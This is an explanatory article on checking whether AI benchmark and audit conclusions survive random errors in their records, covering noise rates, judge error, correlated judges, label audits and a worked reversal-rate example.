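# Testing AI evaluation and audit results against random errors in their data

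## What the test is and where random errors enter

An AI evaluation gives a system a set of tasks and turns its responses into a score, a ranking or a pass. An audit checks a claim about the system against such results, logs and documents. Both rely on stored data, called the *record* here. A multiple-choice test needs an answer key, a leaderboard needs the votes of the people who compared the answers, and a fairness audit needs data on which group each person belongs to. The *conclusion* is the statement on which someone then acts, such as "model A beats model B" or "the system passes".

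The test checks whether evaluators would have reached the same conclusion if their records had been somewhat wrong. Records contain mistakes, and usually nobody knows which entries are wrong, so an analyst adds more mistakes on purpose. The analyst copies the record, changes entries at random at a plausible rate, works out the conclusion again, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

A test of the record changes only what the evaluator has recorded and leaves the system and its responses as they were. Most work on AI robustness instead concerns the system's behavior. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness as a system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change. For example, a tester might add noise to the photographs given to an image classifier and check that it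 stays accurate.

### From measurement to decision

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) is a convenient example because its developers ran a small version of this test. The benchmark has 5,500 test cases for ten countries, each paired with one language. Of the test cases, 4,500 are jailbreak prompts, designed to make a model produce harmful content. The other 1,000 are ordinary requests containing a hidden cultural misstep that the model should point out.

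Measurement ends when the model has responded. An LLM judge (a second language model, here GPT-5.2) then reads each response and gives a verdict: harmful or not, aware of the misstep or not. These verdicts are the record. Aggregation is mostly counting. The attack success rate is the share of jailbreak prompts that drew a harmful response. Averaged over the ten countries, it was 2.8% for Claude-4.5-Sonnet and 92.0% for Llama-4-Maverick. The conclusion is the ranking of the models, and the decision might be which model a company chooses for its customers in Korea.

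Native speakers from seven of the countries checked a sample of GPT-5.2's verdicts. They agreed with it on 82.9% of 700 jailbreak responses and 87.6% of 350 cultural ones. Some of the disagreements may be the annotators' mistakes, and with one annotator per country, nobody checked the annotators' judgments. On the cultural half, GPT-5.4 scored 64.4% and Gemini-3-Flash 63.6%. With 1,000 scenarios each, that is a difference of about eight verdicts. Judge and human disagree on roughly one verdict in eight, so judging errors could account for a difference that small. The gap between 2.8% and 92.0% is too large for errors at these rates to explain.

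Other evaluations keep other records, and a single error reaches further in some of them than in others.

| Record | A random error in it | What the error affects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Someone types B where the right answer is C | Every model's score on that item |
| Judge's verdict | The judge passes a wrong answer | One model's score on one item |
| Vote | A user clicks without reading | One match, and slightly the estimated strength of all competitors |
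| Group label | A clerk enters a person under the wrong group | The rates of two groups at once |
| Human completion time | The timer runs through a lunch break | The task's difficulty rating, and the estimated ability of every model that tried it |

Errors in answer keys can last for years. Land (2026) points out in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that benchmark makers freeze labels at release and later benchmarks copy them, errors included. Of the items flagged by Land's statistical screen for bad labels, 81% were mislabeled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the rest. Land traced the errors to mechanical labeling rules, mistakes inherited from source datasets and ambiguous questions. The first two can cause the same kind of error in many items, so a model that treats errors as random and independent is only a rough approximation.

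Errors in an answer key affect some conclusions more than others. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined image benchmarks built from pictures that earlier models had failed on, a method that also collects pictures with wrong labels. When the researchers accepted corrected labels alongside the original ones, the score of the best of 103 models rose from 62.5% to 70.5%, enough to turn a fail into a pass if the pass mark were 65%. The ranking changed less. On one of the benchmarks, Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two orderings, was 0.90, meaning about one pair of models in twenty changed order.

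The simplest way to check verdicts for random errors is to run the judge again. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran judges and found that a Claude Haiku judge changed 0.13% to 0.24% of its verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed up to 9.71%. These rates measure only random variation, so a judge that makes the same mistake every time would have a rate of zero.

### The terms for random errors

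The *noise rate*, written ρ, is the probability that an entry is corrupted. Noise is *symmetric* when every class of entry has the same noise rate. Under symmetric noise, a pass/fail record with a true pass rate of p has an expected recorded pass rate of ρ + (1 − 2ρ)p, which is closer to 50%.

In *XL-SafetyBench*, the judge, GPT-5.2, disagrees with humans on 17.1% of jailbreak verdicts. The verdicts cannot have symmetric noise at that rate. If GPT-5.2 got 17.1% of them wrong regardless of the truth, a model that never produced anything harmful would still have an attack success rate of about 17%, but Claude-4.5-Sonnet's is 2.8%. The disagreements must be concentrated in one class of response or in the responses of particular models.

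The rate of *class-conditional* noise depends on the true value of the entry. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes a judge as if it were a medical screening test. The judge's sensitivity s is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its false-positive rate f is the share of wrong answers it accepts. If a model's true accuracy is p, the judge will accept a share sp + f(1 − p) of its responses.

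*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) compares an automatic scorer with a separate language model on 288 rows and gives the counts needed to calculate both error rates. The scorer wrongly accepted 18 of 164 negatives (11%) and wrongly rejected 4 of 124 positives (3%). The overall agreement of 92.4% doesn't show this difference between the two rates.

The false-positive rate also ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across the study's prompt conditions, although the counts per condition are small and an exploratory regression did not reject equal rates. If those extremes were real, two conditions with the same true rate of 50% would show recorded rates of about 50% and 65%. Noise that differs between competitors can therefore put the wrong one ahead on average, whereas symmetric noise at a single rate narrows the gap between them.

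The *reversal rate* is the share of corrupted copies of the record in which the conclusion changes. The conclusion must be either true or false of each copy. *XL-SafetyBench* made 1,000 copies, flipping labels at random based on the observed disagreement rates. It found that, among models built for a single country, those with lower attack success tended to give more irrelevant or incoherent responses. The correlation was −0.81 in the original record and stayed below −0.766 in every copy, so the conclusion "the correlation is below −0.7" has a reversal rate of zero in 1,000.

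For the model rankings, they reported an average Spearman correlation with the original order of between 0.933 and 0.975, depending on the assumed error rates. That is harder to act on, because swapping first with second, third with fourth, and so on in a ranking of ten models moves every model and produces a new winner, yet still gives a Spearman correlation of 0.94.

The same errors can also leave one conclusion intact and weaken another. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorted benchmark questions by subject with an automatic classifier, then corrupted the subject labels at rates of up to 30%. Model rankings within each subject hardly changed, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.956 at the highest rate of random noise. The paper also found that many pairs of models change places from one subject to another, but the share of such pairs fell as the noise rose, to 15.6% at the highest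 rate, presumably because mixing up the labels makes the subjects more alike.

Each voter compares two responses at a time, so a leaderboard based on votes needs its own model to combine them into a single scale. The *Bradley-Terry model* gives each competitor i a strength θᵢ and sets the odds that i beats j at exp(θᵢ − θⱼ). Equal strengths mean even odds, and a lead of 0.7 means odds of about two to one. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. If some voters choose at random, recorded win rates move toward one half and the estimated gaps between strengths shrink.

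### Sampling error, reworded prompts and bias

*Sampling error* comes from having too few items. A different draw of questions would have given a different score even if every result had been recorded correctly. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) shows how large this error can be on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks. One entry scored 76.8% and tied for fifth through seventh place, but the 80% interval for its rank ran from third to fifteenth.

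Evaluators often measure sampling error with a *bootstrap*. The analyst draws n items with replacement from a record of n items, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and computes the score. The analyst repeats this a thousand or more times and takes the middle 95% of the scores as the confidence interval. Each item keeps its recorded verdict. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, does not correct its pass/fail score for judge error, so "the only thing resampled is which questions were asked". *When Text Misleads* (2026) resamples whole dialogues 10,000 times and warns that its intervals do not account for labeling decisions.

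The width of the bootstrap interval reflects the scatter added by random errors already in the record, but the interval has the wrong center. Suppose a model truly passes 90% of 1,000 items, and random errors flip 5% of the verdicts, with passes and fails equally likely to be flipped. The expected recorded score is 86%, with an interval from about 84% to 88%. With 10,000 items, the interval narrows to between 85.3% and 86.7%, so the true value is even further outside it.

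Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same pattern for a related source of error, the choice of judge and prompt. Messing computed 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt on data from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built from human votes. These intervals contained the target value reasonably often with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000.

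A bootstrap can be designed to include judge error. For its partial-credit scores, *Chronologic* also resamples the judgments and the judge's calibration. Other intervals leave out even the error from sampling questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of statistical guidance from the US standards institute, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on the wider population of similar questions. An interval for benchmark accuracy need not allow for the choice of questions, so it can be much narrower. The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents, publishes intervals that reflect only the variation between repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. For 4 of the 16 neighboring pairs of models, these intervals don't overlap. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software around the model, the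 intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

In *prompt perturbation*, the analyst rewords the questions, runs the model again and scores the new responses, whereas corrupting a record requires no model runs. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, compared original wordings with natural variations for seven small open models on eight tasks. In 38 of the 56 combinations, the original wording gave a systematically higher or lower score, by up to 15 percentage points. Even a perfect record of the original run would not show this effect, so a result can be robust to corrupted records and still depend on how the questions are worded.

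*Systematic bias* is the hardest of the three to separate from record errors, because a biased judge also writes wrong entries. Its errors, however, tend to go in the same direction. Random flips start from the existing record, so they cannot reveal that the whole record is skewed. *XL-SafetyBench* states that its simulations "do not rule out systematic bias".

A test can also be biased because of what it measures, even when every entry is correct. Messing gives the example of a toxicity benchmark that omits coded hate speech and so yields a precise but incomplete estimate. *XL-SafetyBench* reports that several of the single-country models had low attack success because they answered jailbreak prompts with irrelevant or incoherent text. Each of these responses is correctly labeled "not harmful", but it would be wrong to conclude that the models can identify what to refuse.

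### The steps of the test

1. **Estimate the errors.** Someone compares a sample of entries with a more trustworthy source. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the network formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, asks evaluators to validate LLM judges against human judgments on a representative sample. Skipping this step leads to tests at the wrong rate. One simulation in *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* found negligible disruption to rankings at error rates up to 1.5%, while the classifier got the subject wrong about 13% of the time in validation. The later simulation, which went up to 30%, covers the realistic range.
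2. **Inject them.** The analyst corrupts many copies of the record at the estimated rates, by class where the rates differ. This needs the individual entries. NAAIMES advises evaluators to keep full logs, including those of the judge, and without them an outsider with only the final score cannot run the test.
3. **Read the effect.** The analyst recomputes the conclusion in each copy and counts the reversals, having written down beforehand what counts as one.
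4. **Compare with chosen corruption.** An adversary who picks which entries to change may need far fewer of them than chance does.
5. **Certify.** For some conclusions a proof or a statistical bound, called a *certificate*, can cover all corruption of a stated kind and size, including patterns that no simulation happened to draw.
6. **Report.** Readers need the noise rates and their source, the type of noise, the number of copies and the reversal rate for each conclusion that matters to the decision.

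## Estimating how much error the records contain and of what kind

A reversal rate means little unless the assumed noise rate is realistic. Most conclusions will look stable if the assumed rate is 1%, and few will if it is 30%. The most defensible way to estimate the rate is to draw a random sample of entries, check each one against the best available evidence, and count the mistakes.

Suppose a checker goes through 300 randomly drawn entries of an answer key and finds 12 errors. The estimate is p̂ = 12/300 = 4%. The Wilson interval is a good confidence interval for a proportion this small. With n entries, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are

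(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

which gives 2.3% and 6.9%. The analyst should then run the test at 2.3%, 4% and 6.9%. If the conclusion holds at 4% but not at 6.9%, the thing to do is check more entries, and halving the interval takes about four times as many. A clean sample doesn't justify a noise rate of zero either. After no errors in 300, the true rate could still be about 1%.

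Checkers also make mistakes. If the checker errs on a share r of pass/fail entries, independently of the errors in the record, the checker and the record will disagree on a share ρ(1 − r) + r(1 − ρ) of entries, where ρ is the record's noise rate. If r is 2% and they disagree on 4% of entries, ρ is only 2.1%, so about half of the apparent errors are the checker's own. A third person can settle the disagreements, but this won't reveal errors that the checker shares with the record.

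A noise rate also needs a unit, such as errors per ballot or errors per digit. *Random errors are not necessarily politically neutral* (2020) discusses a check of 1,510 scanned ballots from Australian Senate elections that found four errors, or 0.26% of ballots. If every voter wrote six numbers, the rate per digit is 0.04%, with an interval from 0.01% to 0.11%. Changing digits at the per-ballot rate would then inject six times too many errors. Other estimates of the per-digit rate were as high as 0.38%, well above the interval, which accounts for sampling error but not for wrong assumptions.

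### Measuring twice and comparing with trusted labels

If evaluators have no better way to estimate the error, they can measure the same entries again. Two independent measurements of a pass/fail entry, each with noise rate ρ, disagree with probability 2ρ(1 − ρ), so 10% disagreement implies a noise rate of 5.3%. For numerical entries, half the average squared difference between two measurements estimates the variance of the error. Like rerunning a judge, repeating a measurement doesn't reveal mistakes that occur every time. The section on capability trends covers the noise in human completion times, as estimated by the evaluation organization METR.

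The number of different items matters as well as the number of repeats. *Instability Floors* (2026) measured how much the actions of clinical AI agents vary when the case stays the same, so that a fairness audit would not mistake this variation for bias. An early version with four patient vignettes gave a rate of 0.136. The main study, with sixteen vignettes and ten runs of each, gave 0.087, and a subset of four of those vignettes gave 0.039. The estimates from the two sets of four vignettes therefore differed by a factor of more than three, and the paper does not claim that sixteen are enough.

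Comparing a judge's verdicts with trusted labels should show how often the judge passes responses that should fail and how often it fails responses that should pass. Experts often sample by verdict, because the record contains the verdicts, and then have to convert the results into these two rates. Suppose a judge passes 900 responses and fails 100, and experts recheck 100 of each. They find 5 wrong passes and 10 wrong fails, which scale up to 45 wrong passes and 10 wrong fails in the whole record. Of the 135 responses that deserved to fail (45 + 90), the judge passed 45, a false-positive rate of 33%, even though only 5% of its passes were wrong. Of the 865 that deserved to pass, it failed 10, or 1.2%.

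Each of these rates comes from only part of the sample, so the intervals are wide. The scorer in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* has error rates of 11% (95% interval 7% to 17%) and 3% (1% to 8%). If harmful responses are rare, a random sample of 300 may contain fewer than ten of them, and the experts will need to look for more.

### Automatic detection followed by human checks

Checking entries at random is slow when errors are rare. If 1% of entries are wrong, a checker reads about 100 entries to find one mistake. Automatic methods pick out suspicious entries for people to review.

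*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) uses a method called *confident learning* to find likely label errors. A classifier that was not trained on an item gives it a probability for each class. The method uses these probabilities to estimate how often items of each true class carry each label. The estimated noise rate is the share of items whose label differs from their true class, and the method flags that share of the items, starting with those whose labels fit the probabilities worst. Five crowd workers then checked each flagged item, and it counted as an error if fewer than three of them supported the original label. The workers confirmed 51% of the flags on average, so the estimates would have been far too high without the human check.

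Other methods use the answers of many models. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a benchmark's average score measures a single ability. If so, models that get one question right should tend to get the others right. A question that strong models get wrong and weak ones get right breaks this pattern and may have a wrong answer key. Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks and found flaws in up to 84% of them.

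A high confirmation rate doesn't show how many errors the method missed. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) compared its automatic signals with expert labels on 373 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Experts had found 9 flawed questions, and the signals caught between 2 and 4 of them. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) corrected questions that one system had answered confidently but got no credit for, and it acknowledges that the error rate of the whole benchmark "remains unmeasured" without a uniform random audit.

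Checking a sample of the unflagged items gives an estimate of how many faults the method missed. Land flagged 874 of 19,164 items. The fault rate was 81% among the flagged items and 3% among the rest, which gives about 710 faulty items in the first group and 550 in the second. The overall rate is between 6% and 7%, and because the unflagged group is so much larger, it contains more than two fifths of the faulty items despite its low fault rate. The total is approximate because a language model assigned these labels by weighing the judgments of several others.

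Some human checks are too small to give precise estimates. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), physicians agreed with an automated audit in all 7 reviews, but the 95% interval for the true rate of agreement extends down to about 65%.

The error count also depends on how strict the reviewers are. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) looked for errors in the test split of HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences between pairs of chatbot responses, and asked three language models to arbitrate. One of them confirmed 191 errors, at least two agreed on 118, and all three agreed on 38. An analyst with several such counts should run the test with both the lowest and the highest.

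### Measured error rates in AI benchmarks

Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. The rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. More recent audits of language model benchmarks have often found much higher rates, though they count more kinds of fault and many focused on material where faults were likely.

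In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised examples from fifteen benchmarks to make "platinum" versions that minimize label errors and ambiguities. They found that frontier models still failed on simple tasks such as elementary math word problems, and that label errors had hidden these failures. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a model that never errs and a model that errs on 1% of questions both score around 95%, so the second model's errors are easy to mistake for label errors.

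One of the fifteen was GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Truong and colleagues cite an error rate of about 5% for it, but count 88 invalid questions among the 997 in their own experiment, which is nearly 9%. (DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after the revision; the section on accuracy scores covers such reversals.) Their expert then found 16 more invalid questions that the revision had missed. When they also counted faults in the grading software, about 30% of the first 100 questions were affected. Nearly all of these were grading faults, such as accepting "$7" but rejecting "$7.00". Verdicts can therefore contain many errors even when the answer key has almost none, so the analyst needs the error rate of whichever record the test will corrupt. Secondhand figures can also confuse the unit. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), a news article on this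 work, gives one in twenty as the share of benchmarks, rather than questions, that are invalid.

Audits of harder benchmarks have found even more errors. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts review the 2,500 expert-level questions in Humanity's Last Exam and could verify only 668 without changes. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found that correcting the labels in two datasets, which pair English sentences with first-order logic formulas, raised models' accuracy by 11 to 23 percentage points.

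OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of that benchmark's 500 software-repair problems. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve, so the error rate in the sample does not apply to the whole set. However, the audit implies that at least 16% of the benchmark is faulty, even if the other 362 problems are flawless. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then audited that too and withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken.

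| Benchmark | Share at fault | Source | What to bear in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten test sets (2021) | 3.3% on average | Northcutt and colleagues | People checked only flagged labels, so the true rate is higher |
| GSM8K | 9% of 997 | Truong and colleagues | Leaves out grading faults |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 46% revised, 28% unresolved | Zhai and colleagues | Includes faults in the explanations, which do not affect scores |
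| SWE-bench Verified | 59% of 138 | OpenAI | Covers only problems that a model often failed |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 27% to 34% of 731 | OpenAI | Reviewers saw only flagged tasks |
| FOLIO | About 42.5% of 275 | *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* | Covers the validation split |

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, shows that an early estimate of an error rate can be much too low. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that Epoch AI, the research group behind the benchmark, originally put the error rate at 7%. By October 2025 Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems, and used 10% as a conservative figure. In May 2026 a notice on Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch's June 2026 update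 addressed errors in 42% of the problems by correcting 135 and removing 12.

In October 2025 Epoch estimated that the models of the day would solve at most 70% of the problems, however often one ran them. It subtracted 10% for errors, the old rate, and inferred that about 20% of the problems were too hard for the models. If most of the errors found later were fatal, they could account for the whole unsolved 30%. Counting only the errors that people happen to report gives a lower limit on the error rate. Epoch called its 10% conservative, and a systematic review found about four times that rate.

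### Choosing the form of the noise

The same noise rate can do very different things depending on which entries it strikes. The main choices are these:

| Form | What happens to an entry | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric flips | It flips with the same probability whatever its true value | Rechecking finds similar error rates in every class, as with typing slips |
| Class-conditional flips | The probability of a flip depends on the true value | The error rates of the classes clearly differ |
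| Item-dependent flips | The probability depends on the item's subject, difficulty or source | Errors concentrate in some groups of items |
| Missing entries | It disappears | Judges time out or produce unreadable verdicts |
| Additive noise | A number shifts by a random amount | Repeated measurements differ by similar amounts for small and large values |
| Multiplicative noise | A number changes by a random percentage | The differences grow in proportion to the value |

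Real errors are seldom symmetric, although symmetric flips are easier to model when the recheck found only 12 errors, because they need just one rate. Northcutt and colleagues point out that a photograph of a tiger is more likely to be mislabeled "cheetah" than "CD player", and their human checks showed that most errors were systematic. In software benchmarks, the direction of the error depends on the fault. Overly strict tests, the most common problem in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, reject correct solutions, while tests that check too little accept incomplete ones.

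Jackson, Groth and Harmouch (2025) show in *Fault Lines* how much the form of the errors can matter. They corrupted the labels used to train classifiers. One robust model lost little performance with 40% of labels flipped at random. When the flips depended on both the true class and a characteristic such as poverty or age, a rate of 7% reduced a neural network's AUC, a measure of how well it separates the classes, by an average of 4.4%. These results are a reason to test evaluation records against more than the mildest form of error, but the figures themselves don't carry over, because training can average out random errors in a way that scoring cannot.

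To simulate missing entries, analysts usually start by deleting values completely at random, as *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance* (Budach et al., 2022) does. Its procedure counts gaps already in the data toward the target rate, so the analyst doesn't add too many. But gaps often have a cause. When Kohli (2026) collected verdicts from nine language models for *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, 21 of the 28 unreadable verdicts came from a single model.

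Multiplicative noise usually suits completion times better than additive noise. A ten-minute error matters much more for a five-minute task than for one that takes a week, and additive noise can push short times below zero. A common model multiplies the true time by e^ε, where ε is normally distributed around zero. This leaves the median unchanged but raises the average, by 13% if ε has a standard deviation of 0.5. Estimates of average time will therefore rise as the noise grows.

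For numeric data, the analyst also has to decide whether the error is classical or Berkson. In *classical error*, the recorded value W equals the true value X plus noise U that is independent of X (W = X + U). Someone who starts a stopwatch a little early or late produces this kind of error. In *Berkson error*, the true value equals the recorded value plus noise that is independent of W (X = W + U). This happens when evaluators record a group's average time for every task in the group. If that average is 30 minutes, the true times scatter around 30 minutes.

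The distinction between classical and Berkson error matters when the recorded number is used to predict something else, such as a model's score from task length. Classical error multiplies the slope of a straight-line fit by Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(U)), where X is the true value and U is the error. If the error variance is a quarter of the variance of the true values, the slope shrinks to 80% of its true size. Berkson error doesn't change the expected slope and only adds scatter around the line. The type of error also affects how to interpret a copy of the record with added noise. Under Berkson error, the copy is a possible version of the truth. Under classical error, it has about twice the error variance of the original, so it shows how further errors would change the result but gives little direct evidence of what the result would be without errors.

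### Testing whether errors are independent

Random corruption strikes each entry separately. Panels of judges are a good place to test that assumption, because evaluators often use them in the hope that the judges' errors will cancel out. If five judges each err on 35% of items, independently, the majority errs when at least three of them do:

10(0.35)³(0.65)² + 5(0.35)⁴(0.65) + (0.35)⁵ ≈ 0.235.

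If all five judges make the same errors, the majority errs 35% of the time and the other four judges add nothing to the first. *VSTRESS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulated both independent and shared errors, using 512 records with five corrupted verdicts on each. With 35% symmetric noise, majority voting raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) from 0.658 to 0.774. As the judges shared more of their errors, the gain shrank to zero. At a noise rate of 65%, where the typical judge is wrong more often than right, voting lowered balanced accuracy from 0.359 to 0.236. These experiments confirm the arithmetic, but the researchers chose how correlated the errors were.

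Kohli measured correlated errors in real AI judges. Nine models from seven families classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The majority answer of 100 human annotators was treated as correct. The judges' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%. If their errors had been independent, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, while fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

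The average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, was 0.391. For a panel of k judges, the *effective number* of independent judges is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

or 2.2 for these nine. With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 2.6. Some correlation is natural, since some items are hard for everyone. Kohli allowed for this by estimating the error rates separately for items on which the human annotators disagreed little, moderately or a lot, which explained only 7% of the shortfall. Items that confuse people may not be the ones that confuse language models, though, so difficulty could account for more than that.

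Newer and better judges share more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an error correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were 91% to 93% accurate on the same 400 comparisons. The three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Ten judgments from five small open-weight models, each prompted in two ways, had an error correlation of about 0.2 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judgments. Choosing judges from different companies did not help much, because the errors of frontier models from different companies were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models.

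Hossain and colleagues also found that, on one set of 100-item samples, the difference between two systems was significant 79% of the time under a test that treated every vote as independent, but 52% of the time under a test that treated each item as one observation. To measure shared errors on another record, an evaluator needs a small set of trusted labels, because they cannot tell from votes alone whether judges agree on the truth or on a mistake. The trusted labels can contain some errors. When the researchers randomly flipped up to 10% of theirs, the estimated correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226.

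Errors can also be shared between items. The clinical benchmark in *Scalable Stewardship* covers 55 kinds of medical calculation, and one recurring fault was a wrong rule for combining a patient's features into a score. Such a rule can cause errors in every item that uses it. With 1,000 items and independent errors at 4%, the number of errors has a standard deviation of about 6. If errors instead affect whole blocks of 20 items, the average is still 40 errors, but the standard deviation is 28. The analyst can check for shared errors by sorting those found in the recheck by template, source or annotator. Twelve errors spread over ten equally common templates are compatible with independence, but if all twelve are in one template, they are not, and the analyst should corrupt whole templates at a time.

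### Errors that cluster on hard or ambiguous items

Flipping records at a uniform rate assumes that easy items are as likely to be wrong as hard ones. Zhai and colleagues found that the defects in Humanity's Last Exam show "systematic structure rather than uniform random noise". Among the questions that failed the first check, 37% of the mathematics answers were invalid, while in engineering and the humanities, reviewers mostly could not decide whether the answer was right.

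A wrong answer key makes any question look hard, which can exaggerate the link between errors and difficulty. GPT-5.2 scored 14% on the questions that Zhai and colleagues later revised, compared with 33% on the full set. After the corrections, it scored 52% on the same questions and 43% on the full set, so the revised questions were not unusually hard. In FrontierMath, Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in the hardest tier (38%) and 128 of the 300 others (43%). An analyst looking for clusters of errors should therefore group items by subject, source or human ratings of difficulty, not by how often models fail.

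If errors are concentrated in hard questions, uniform flips can overstate their effect on a model's score and understate their effect on its lead over another model. Suppose two models both answer 900 easy questions correctly, and on 100 hard ones model A gets 60 right and model B gets 40, so A leads by 96% to 94%. Suppose also that 50 of the 1,000 answer keys are wrong, and that a wrong key turns a correct answer into a recorded mistake. If the wrong keys are spread evenly, A's expected score drops by 4.8 points and its lead shrinks from 2.0 points to 1.9. If they are all on hard questions, A's expected score drops by only 3.0 points, but its lead shrinks to 1.0.

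## Injecting the errors and measuring how often the conclusion changes

Once the analyst has estimated the noise rate and chosen the form of the noise, the test runs as follows.

1. Write the conclusion as a statement that is either true or false of any copy of the record, such as "A's score is higher than B's", and decide what a tie means.
2. Freeze the record and the code that computes the conclusion.
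3. Choose the noise rates. Include zero, the estimated rate, both ends of its interval and at least one much higher rate.
4. At each rate, make many corrupted copies and log the random seed, so that anyone can recreate every copy.
5. Run the whole calculation again on each copy, including any filtering and weighting. Save the conclusion, the scores and the number of entries that changed.
6. For each rate, compute the reversal rate and the average shift in each score. For a ranking, also compute Kendall's tau, defined below.

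The first step has to come before the analyst sees any results, because an analyst who has seen them can nearly always find a version of the conclusion that the injected errors don't change. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* provides a template for registering such choices in advance.

The fifth step matters because filters and weights often depend on the noisy entries. If an evaluator drops every question that all the models got wrong, each corrupted copy will lose a different set of questions. Reusing the original list would treat the choice of which questions to drop as free of error.

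Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, ran a test of this kind on a benchmark of questions about whether it is wise to use a tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. Language models had rated the strength of each tool on a three-step scale, and a rule computed the correct answers from these ratings. When a model from another family rated a sample of the tools, its ratings differed from the originals for 32.7% of them. The researchers therefore kept the tested models' responses fixed, moved 32.7% of the ratings by one step at random, recomputed the answer key and refitted their statistical model. They repeated this 300 times. The changed ratings altered 10.7% of the correct answers, so flipping 32.7% of the answers directly would have injected about three times too much noise.

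### A worked example

Suppose model A passes 840 of 1,000 items and model B passes 800, and the analyst flips each of the 2,000 verdicts independently with probability ρ. A's expected lead falls from 40 items to 40(1 − 2ρ), for reasons that the next section explains. Each verdict contributes a variance of ρ(1 − ρ), so the lead varies from copy to copy with a standard deviation of √(2000ρ(1 − ρ)). With this many items the lead is close to normally distributed, and the probability that B finishes ahead is about

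Φ(−(40(1 − 2ρ) + 0.5) / √(2000ρ(1 − ρ))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the 0.5 allows for the fact that scores are whole numbers.

| Noise rate ρ | A's expected lead | Standard deviation of the lead | B ahead | B ahead or level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 36 | 9.7 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 32 | 13.4 | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 24 | 17.9 | 8.5% | 9.4% |
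| 30% | 16 | 20.5 | 21.0% | 22.5% |
| 50% | 0 | 22.4 | 49.1% | 50.9% |

The last two columns differ only when A and B tie, because a tie makes "B does not beat A" true and "A's score is higher than B's" false.

B overtakes A in 5% of copies when the noise rate is between 16% and 17%. If a recheck had put the noise rate between 2.3% and 6.9%, another round of errors at that rate would rarely change the conclusion, since even at 6.9% B overtakes A in only about one copy in a thousand.

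The number of changed verdicts is a poor guide to whether the conclusion will change. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that LLM judges had an average flip rate of 13.6% when they judged each response once with random sampling. It concludes that a 100-question benchmark has 13.6 incorrect outcomes per run, enough to reverse gaps of up to ten points with non-trivial probability. But a changed verdict can also correct an error, and changes in opposite directions cancel out. If two models are ten points apart on 100 pass/fail questions and 13.6% of the verdicts flip independently, the order reverses in about 5% of runs.

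### Choosing which entries to corrupt

The analyst should inject simulated errors at the stage where the real errors arose. An error in an answer key affects every model's score, while an error in a verdict affects only one model's, and confusing the two can change the reversal rate severalfold.

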